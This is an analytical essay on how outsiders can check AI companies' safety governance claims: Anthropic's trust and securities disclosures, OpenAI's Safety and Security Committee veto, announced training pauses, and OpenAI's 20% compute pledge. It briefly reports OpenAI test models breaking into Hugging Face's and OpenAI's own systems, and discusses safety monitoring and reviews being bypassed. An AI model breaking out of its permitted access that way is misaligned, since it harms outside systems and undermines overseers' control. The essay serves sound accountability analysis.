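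The buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over a blog post, by contrast, generally have to rely on a broader anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, and must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The directors and the banks that underwrote the offering are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks had strong reasons of their own to check Anthropic's description of its governance.

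Their checks are not an attestation, because nobody signed a public report confirming that the trust works as described. The SEC does not vouch for the filing's contents either, and Anthropic had to say so on the cover. The filing is very strong evidence that the trust's powers exist, since readers can inspect the agreement, but much weaker evidence about how the trust uses them.

Some statements in the filing are also easier to enforce through liability than others. If the trust did not elect a majority of the directors, a buyer could readily prove it. Anthropic's statement that the trust "is intended to operate as an independent body" would be much harder to prove false, because it describes a hope. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves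 out important facts about its basis. Section 11 compensates buyers for losses on their shares, so it would not help members of the public endangered by a misstatement.

Listed companies must also report certain events on the SEC's Form 8-K, normally within four business days. These include the resignation or appointment of a director, a change of control, a material change to stockholders' rights, the results of stockholder votes, and any amendment of the charter or bylaws that the company has not already disclosed in a proxy statement, which it sends out before a stockholder vote. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies and an executive officer knows it, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it.

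These rules would have helped when Kreps resigned in May 2026, but Anthropic was still private, so loops, citing a LinkedIn post by Kreps, could only presume the reason was a conflict of interest. If a director resigned in protest now, Anthropic would have to explain it publicly within days.

Outsiders cannot count on hearing promptly that a trustee has left, because no item on the form specifically covers trustees, who serve one of the company's stockholders and not the company itself. Anthropic may announce new trustees, as it has before, and it might have to report a change to the trust agreement if the change materially affected stockholders' rights.

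### How critics and defenders read the structure

Much of the disagreement depends on whom the company needs protection from. Anthropic is now very well protected from impatient investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that benefit status is meant for cases like Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, which was too high for the directors to refuse even if they thought he was the wrong owner (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A hostile buyer also could not vote out Anthropic's directors.

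The structure offers less protection from the co-founders. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic largely as they like for as long as the Class F share lasts. Anthropic defends the arrangement in the filing, as quoted by Reuters, by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Outsiders cannot test that claim, and founders who cared only about keeping control would make it too.

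The Class F share is weak evidence of good intentions, because founder control has become ordinary. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Class T share is better evidence, because very few founders let people with no stake in the company elect most of its board, and founders who wanted only control would have little reason to. It would be stronger evidence if the founders could not take part in overruling the trust.

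Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

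Other experts doubt that anyone could show that the trustees had failed. The Associated Press found that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. For example, Anthropic chose the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and assessed its own progress towards them. It does make the report public and plans to publish one annually, which is more than Delaware law requires, and the trust contributes a closing commentary. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

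Deciding whether to release a dangerous but profitable model would be such a test, and Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who would have the final say. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board. Even if the trust filled all four of its seats with cautious directors, they might hear about a release only after the executives had approved it.

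## Power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee the formal power to stop a release even if the company's executives want to go ahead. The committee is a small group of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure, so there is good public evidence that it exists. There was almost no public evidence about its use until the committee's chair testified in court in May 2026.

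### Who sits on the committee and what it can stop

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee until September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left, the committee went from making recommendations to having the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder named the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined in September 2026.

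The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains California's conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones. Under both, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and halt its release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. California also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

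The committee's power before a model is ready for release is less clear. It oversees "model development and deployment", but the California agreement does not say whether it can stop a training run or an internal test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto that covered only releases would not have prevented this. The contract or a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024 may specify whether the committee can stop training and testing, but OpenAI has published neither.

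Under the agreements, OpenAI's directors may also consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, while on other matters they must balance it against stockholders' financial interests. Anyone can find this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, but it governs directors' reasons, which outsiders can't observe. For example, a director who approved a model because a rival was about to launch could say that the model had seemed safe enough.

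The rule also depends on what counts as a safety decision, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. Christiano is a non-voting observer on that board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so they must ignore stockholders' financial interests when dealing with safety but must consider them in most other business.

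The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the company. It held about 26% of the shares at the restructuring, and it will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this interest could bias the committee towards speed. It probably affects members less than a personal stake would, since the shares would belong to the nonprofit.

### What the attorneys general can find out

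Under the California agreement, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. It must also give the office the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

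The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to certain major changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's own rights, including its sole right to appoint the company's directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

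No clause in the agreement requires OpenAI to report when the committee halts a release or when executives resist it. Officials could ask at a quarterly meeting, but the public might not hear the answer. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the agreement does not say the report must cover the committee's decisions.

The attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf, which members of the public cannot do for themselves under benefit-corporation law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and her office considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that either office could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To intervene, officials would have to know what the committee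 had seen and why it had approved the model. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, reports that the California attorney general's office announced in September 2026 that it was investigating the Hugging Face breach.

### How well OpenAI has kept its 20 concessions

In September 2026 the coalition reviewed the 20 concessions the two offices had obtained (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The reviewers work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also found xAI's Nevada filings. They are not neutral, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence for it.

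| Rating | Number | Concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors; same mission for both bodies; publication of OpenAI's Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's approval of major changes; committee's status and approval right; chair's independence and access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors on both boards |
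| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board; annual public report |

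The most common rating, "presumed compliant", mostly means that the reviewers had seen no sign of a breach, which is weak evidence of compliance when a breach would not be publicly visible. For example, the reviewers presumed that the committee still had its approval right without seeing the contract that grants it. Outsiders can check four of the five "compliant" items from public documents or OpenAI's website. The fifth, the power to halt releases, rests on Kolter's testimony.

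The reviewers doubted that directors considered only the mission when deciding on safety, but they had less direct evidence for this than for their other doubts. They accepted that the rule was in the company's certificate, but thought the Hugging Face breach raised questions about whether OpenAI was following it. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation, then advised that stopping it "was not required". This suggests poor judgement but does not show that the directors put profit first, and they may not have known about the activity. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

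The doubt about whether OpenAI's directors are independent is largely about how independence is defined. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company meets a narrow test. But the reviewers counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major customer. Under the agreement, the company's own board decides which ties could compromise a director's judgement. OpenAI could therefore comply with the wording with a board that many outsiders would not call independent.

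The committee's resources are a more serious problem. The reviewers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge. If the committee has no staff of its own, its part-time members must rely heavily on the people whose work they are reviewing.

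The agreement requires OpenAI to supply the services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, which is looser than the requirement to staff the committee properly that *OpenAI Report Card* describes. The nonprofit's board has the final word if it and the company disagree, so if the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit has not insisted on them.

OpenAI resolved one of the undecided items soon after the review. The two offices had required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. California's wording, "at least one current" director, could have meant someone already on the board in 2025. But even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, although it says the move looks more like public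 relations than proactive governance.

The choice of Christiano seems more informative than the timing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If OpenAI had wanted a docile committee, it could have found an easier candidate, and Christiano would attract wide attention if he resigned in protest. He also asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult when a committee meets in private.

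OpenAI does not appear to have answered the review publicly. LAist reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in 2025 how the company would preserve the nonprofit's independence. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that the committee "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI" and that the attorneys general had helped strengthen the arrangement.

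Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, however, testified in court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The reviewers took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not see the nonprofit as an overseer. They may have read too much into his testimony, because he was asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers.

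### Whether the committee has used its power

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", since nothing showed that it had ever made the company follow its values. A few days later, O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter had confirmed in an interview that the committee could request delays. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

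Six months later, Kolter answered the question under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he testified. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said OpenAI had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

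Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has used its power. He had direct knowledge and faced penalties for lying, although as chair he also had a reason to present the committee as effective. The testimony largely answers Weissman, at least on safety. Kolter's earlier refusal had revealed little, since he could have given the same answer whether the committee had intervened twice or never.

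There is much less evidence that the committee's power has had an effect. Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders still lack details about when and why the committee intervened. It might have held a model back for three days while staff finished a report, or for three months while they rebuilt its safeguards. The lack of pushback from executives could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that mattered little to them.

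The public learned about the two requests because Musk had sued OpenAI over its charitable mission, not because a safety rule required disclosure. Outsiders can't count on another such lawsuit. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, is addressed to the committee and two other bodies. The committee does not have to disclose whether it acted on the letter.

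### What an unused veto shows

Before Kolter testified, outsiders had to decide how much to infer from the absence of any known intervention. Suppose that an effective committee would intervene in 10% of releases, that an ineffective one would never intervene, and that half of all interventions become public. If the committee is effective, each release has a 5% chance of producing a public intervention. The probability of seeing none in ten releases is then:

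0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the committee is ineffective, the probability of seeing none is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60, so an observer who was 50% confident that the committee was effective would become about 37% confident.

If OpenAI had to publish every intervention, the probability of seeing none in ten releases would be 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35. The observer's confidence would fall to about 26%. Without the publication rule, it would take about 21 releases with no known intervention to reach the same figure. (These percentages are illustrations, as before.)

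Defenders of the committee can reply that executives who expect a veto will fix a risky model before submitting it. In the example, an effective committee might then intervene in only 2% of releases. The probability of seeing no public intervention in ten releases would rise to about 90%, and the observer's confidence would fall only from 50% to about 47%.

The reply is reasonable, but it gives outsiders no reason to think that the committee is strong. To support the claim of deterrence, they would need evidence from earlier in the process, such as launch dates that slipped while staff prepared for a review. Kolter's account of the committee's requests for more data is evidence of this kind, but he described the requests only in general terms.

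His testimony also shows that the simple example needs changing, because it assumed that an ineffective committee never intervenes. A weak committee might request a delay that the engineers already wanted, so two interventions wouldn't prove that the committee was effective. If 60% of effective committees would have made at least two formal requests by May 2026, compared with 30% of ineffective ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and confidence that the committee was effective would rise from 50% to about 67%.

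The observer should start that calculation from the original 50%, not the 37% reached earlier. Once the number of interventions is known, the fact that nobody had heard of them mainly shows how well OpenAI kept them confidential.

### GPT-4 and the safety board before the committee

A veto can't deter anyone who can avoid the review. In 2022, before the committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that GPT-4 reached users in India through Microsoft's Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

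Campbell was concerned about the precedent, though she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. She wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, Piedmont Exedra reported, and OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors the safety board had approved three disputed GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one. The directors reportedly learned about the test in India from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

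Outsiders could have known at the time that the safety board existed, but the public record did not show which releases had gone through it. They found out about the skipped reviews years later, from leaks to journalists and then from testimony. Since a company has no reason to announce that it skipped a review, outsiders probably learn about fewer skipped reviews than committee interventions.

The current committee has a stronger legal basis, because two attorneys general can enforce its powers. But they too would first have to find out that a release had bypassed it. OpenAI could make this easier to discover by publishing the date the committee finished reviewing each major release. That would reveal very little to competitors, and employees or investigators could later contradict a false date.

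### What two announced pauses show

AI companies sometimes announce that they have slowed down for safety, as OpenAI did in August 2026 and Anthropic did in November. Slowing down means giving something up, so these announcements should be better evidence than a written policy. Their value as evidence depends on who made the decision and whether the company would have had to stop anyway.

OpenAI's pause involved Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August the company announced that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability, and that a "significant number of workloads" would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after a pause of about two weeks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security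 flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Outsiders can't tell from this whether the committee used its power. In the part of the August announcement that Not For Private Gain quotes, OpenAI wrote only that "we have determined" that Astra might be at the critical level. "We" could mean the executives, an internal group of safety staff or the committee. OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for the company to stop development when a model reaches this level, and makes the staff group responsible for judging whether it has. So managers were probably applying the policy. If so, the pause is evidence that the policy has some effect, but not that the committee does.

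The restart is harder to assess than the pause. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became this capable, because the existing version contained no safeguards for such models. It restarted training and classified Astra as critical without updating the framework. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking whether it was safe to resume.

OpenAI may also have had other reasons to pause. It had just discovered that its agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, so it might have had to secure its systems whatever its policy required. It also probably lost less than two weeks' worth of its total training, because some Astra training continued during the pause and it could have used idle chips for other work.

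Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was longer, but it postponed a training run that had not begun, while OpenAI interrupted one that was under way. Anthropic had more opportunity to plan other uses for its chips, so the cost of each week is harder to estimate.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay himself. His announcement does not show whether the board ordered the delay, approved it or merely heard about it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill most of the board's seats, but if management acted alone, the decision may reflect well on Amodei without showing that the trust can restrain him.

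Anthropic faces a legal risk that OpenAI, which has not yet listed its shares, largely avoids. If Anthropic knowingly misled investors about a delay to its next model, they could sue under the anti-fraud rule that covers public statements by listed companies. This risk makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay. It gives much less assurance about the motive, because investors would find it very hard to prove that the real reason was something else, such as a chip shortage.

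## Computing power for safety research: OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety research. More than three years later, outsiders still can't say whether OpenAI has broken the pledge, even though a numerical pledge should in principle be easier to check than a committee's judgement. Outsiders can't see the records, and OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that one reasonable reading requires many times as much compute as another.

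### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge when it announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to keep AI systems much smarter than humans under human control. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that during the following four years it would dedicate to superintelligence alignment a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date".

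The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, excluding anything it bought later. The phrase may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI gave no schedule for using the compute before then.

People dropped or blurred the limit almost immediately. The South China Morning Post wrote of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include later purchases. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted a post in which Leike himself left out the limit: "20% of compute is not a small amount".

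OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. At the top of the announcement, it introduced the team and promised the compute to "this effort". Later it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. It added that the team's work was in addition to what it was already doing to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. A reader could fairly conclude that the new team would get most of the compute and that routine product safety would get none.

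### What insiders and OpenAI have said since

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He had spoken to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

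OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

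Kahn's sources were in a good position to know what the team had requested and received. They were less likely to know how much compute other teams had spent on the same problem, or what executives planned for later years. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

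They also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI may never have planned to supply the compute it pledged, and the boardroom dispute would explain only part of the shortage.

Leike gave similar evidence under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He gave no figures, but his account deserves more weight than an anonymous one because he had run the team and was risking his reputation.

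None of this proved that OpenAI had broken its pledge. When Fortune published its article, less than a quarter of the four years had passed.

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research. If not, they asked for the actual percentage. They also left out that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023.

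Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He still limited the commitment to the resources "we had secured", but replaced the four years with "a multi-year period" and superintelligence alignment with "AI safety". He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work throughout the company, not for a single team. He also wrote that OpenAI was still keeping the commitment, but did not say how much compute it had used.

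Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) also omitted the limit, describing a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman left it out too in a post that NDTV reproduced, where he wrote that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts.

Kwon was right that OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, and could include the product work that OpenAI described as separate in 2023. Kwon could presumably have obtained the allocation figures, and a high figure would have helped his case. His failure to give one is some evidence that it was low, although OpenAI may have wanted to hide it from competitors or may never have calculated it.

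Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the first widely reported estimate in The New Yorker in 2026, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew's summary of the article omitted "most", which made the whole allocation appear to be on old hardware.

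The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better chips for profitable work. OpenAI disputed this, but the quality of the chips is a separate issue from the percentage.

Members of the team could see which chips they were using, but to work out a percentage they also needed the company's total, which they may have known or estimated. The four people may include some of Kahn's sources, so the two articles are not fully independent evidence.

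Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If accurate, this is the most damaging evidence so far, because Murati helped decide who got compute and her remark would suggest that OpenAI was not saving the team's share for the fourth year. However, the conversation was private, and outsiders have no record of it.

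### How the denominator changes the answer

The New Yorker's percentage is not enough to show whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because it is a share of the company's compute and the pledge was for a share of the compute secured by July 2023. Those two totals differ greatly when a company is growing quickly.

Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 100 units a year when it made the pledge, then grew to 300 and 900 units. The table shows how much compute three readings of the pledge would require each year, both in units and as a share of that year's capacity.

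| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300 units) | Year 3 (900 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (6.7%) | 20 units (2.2%) |
| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years | 5 units (5%) | 5 units (1.7%) | 5 units (0.6%) |
| A fifth of current capacity, every year | 20 units (20%) | 60 units (20%) | 180 units (20%) |

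Over the three years, the pledge requires 260 units under the most generous reading and 15 under the narrowest, about a seventeenth as much. The growth in the example is realistic. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

Now suppose the team received 1.7% of current capacity. In the first year that would be 1.7 units, too little on any of the three readings. In the second year it would be 5 units, exactly what the narrowest reading requires but only a quarter of what the first reading requires. In the third year it would be about 15 units, three times what the narrowest reading requires but less than a tenth of what the most generous reading requires.

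To test the pledge, an outsider therefore needs to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much went to the work, measured in the same units. OpenAI has published neither number. Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the compute secured by July 2023, which is the right denominator, but they could not say how much of the 20% was due in the first year.

Keeping the pledge also takes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI must supply 20 units in total. If its capacity tripled again to 2,700 units in the fourth year, it could supply all 20 that year with 0.7% of its compute, even if it had supplied nothing before. OpenAI could still keep the pledge in this sense before July 2027. The researchers who joined the team in 2023 presumably expected much more compute than that.

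It seems very likely that the Superalignment team received far less compute than OpenAI had led people to expect, and likely that OpenAI's leaders had no firm plan for delivering the rest. It is much less certain that they broke the literal promise.

### What a checkable pledge would specify

| Detail | OpenAI's pledge | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Compute "dedicated" to the work, which could mean reserved, offered or used | Chip-hours that safety projects actually used |
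| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", with no amount given | A published number of chip-hours, or all the compute the company used in the same quarter |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for each quarter |
| Hardware quality | No mention | Published rates for converting each type of chip into a standard unit |
| Safety work | Superintelligence alignment in 2023, "AI safety" in 2024 | A written definition, with examples of projects that count |
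| Reporting | No report promised | A regular report that an outside auditor checks |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could produce such a report. The company would log every job on its chips, with details such as chip type, user and number of hours. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks, for example, the company would publish the totals, its conversion rates, its estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities work.

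The conversion rates matter because an hour on an old chip supports less research than an hour on a new one. If the Superalignment team's chips were a third as fast as OpenAI's average chip, 6 units of raw chip-hours would count as only 2 after conversion. A company could meet a target set in raw chip-hours by giving its safety researchers slow chips that its other teams didn't want.

Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. Training a chatbot on human feedback makes it less likely to give harmful answers, but also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This prevents a company from relabelling its product research as safety work, but excludes some useful safety work. Under OpenAI's 2024 wording, a company could probably count most work that improves both as safety work.

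Monitoring raises the same problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had started monitoring its riskiest internal work with a new system, which added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge. But if OpenAI counted monitoring as a "safety effort", about 17% of the total compute for that work (20 ÷ 120) would qualify without any new alignment research.

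Even a detailed report can support several different percentages for safety's share of compute. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company uses 4% of its compute for research that does not improve capabilities, 4% for classifiers that look for misuse, and 66% for capabilities research and closely related uses. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if it counted the classifiers as safety work.

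A developer's total computing power also depends on what is counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation*, considers it debatable whether that capacity belongs to the developer. A developer that left it out would report a larger share for safety without doing more safety work.

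Outside estimates of OpenAI's total computing power are still rough. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if an outsider learned that OpenAI's safety research used exactly 0.3% of that compute, the safety share could be anywhere between 2% and 3% of OpenAI's total.

A company might object that a fixed share wastes chips when safety researchers have no good use for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tested a related worry in an economic model of a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares tested, committing to one before anyone knew how well safety research would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

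Gan's results also suggest that, under the model's main assumptions, safety research that takes compute from customers should come early. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, an early programme of this kind cut it to 51%. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they are a reason to be wary of a pledge that lets a company leave most of the work until the final year.

Even with an auditor, a company would still have reasons to mislabel its work. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that the company in their example spends on safety research. They designed the method to detect large shifts away from capabilities research, and it might be too coarse to check a small safety share. Records that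 the chips produce might eventually reduce the error.

### Papers, staff, job advertisements and accounts

Without allocation records, outsiders rely on proxies, and safety papers are the easiest to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. A count like this helps show which problems the companies work on, but it is a poor guide to compute because one paper may need a few chips for a week and another may need thousands for a month.

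A safety team's published papers can mislead outsiders about whether it is getting enough computing power. In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a study of whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. An outsider counting papers would have seen a new team producing research within six months. But Kahn's sources said that by then the team was already failing to get the chips it needed, and that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

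Headcounts depend on who counts as a safety researcher. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In 2026 Zico Kolter gave a figure of about 200 in court. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but he was probably using a much broader definition.

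Counting the members of a named team is even less reliable. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. The team's headcount fell to zero, but many of its members may have continued the same work. They may instead have moved to product research, and a staff list would not necessarily show the difference. Headcounts also don't show how much compute each researcher gets, which was the team's complaint.

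Job advertisements show what a company says it wants, and cost almost nothing to publish. OpenAI's pledge was part of one, as the same announcement invited machine learning researchers to apply. Leike later told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". An advertisement may stay online after the company has stopped hiring, and a company can expand its safety staff without placing one. For example, job advertisements could not have revealed Anthropic's plan to move existing staff into alignment.

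Departures are stronger evidence when people explain them. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months before Leike and Sutskever. AI researchers change jobs often, so a fair test would compare the rate at which safety researchers left with the rate for OpenAI's other researchers. Leike's departure is more informative because he named compute as one of his complaints. Silence from departing researchers may only mean that they have signed agreements restricting what they can say.

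Company accounts are the only one of these proxies that auditors check. US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to list safety research separately. Listing on a stock exchange therefore obliges Anthropic to publish audited figures only for its total research spending.

Even if a company reported its safety spending separately, the share in dollars could differ from the share in chip-hours. Salaries might make up most of the cost of a team that uses few chips. A team confined to old chips could use them constantly and still report low costs, because the company would have already written off most of their purchase price. A company might also count the same research as safety spending one year and product development the next, without changing its total research spending.

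### Anthropic's published figure

Anthropic now publishes an estimate of the share of its compute that goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, sets out three measures of what happens inside the company, including how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

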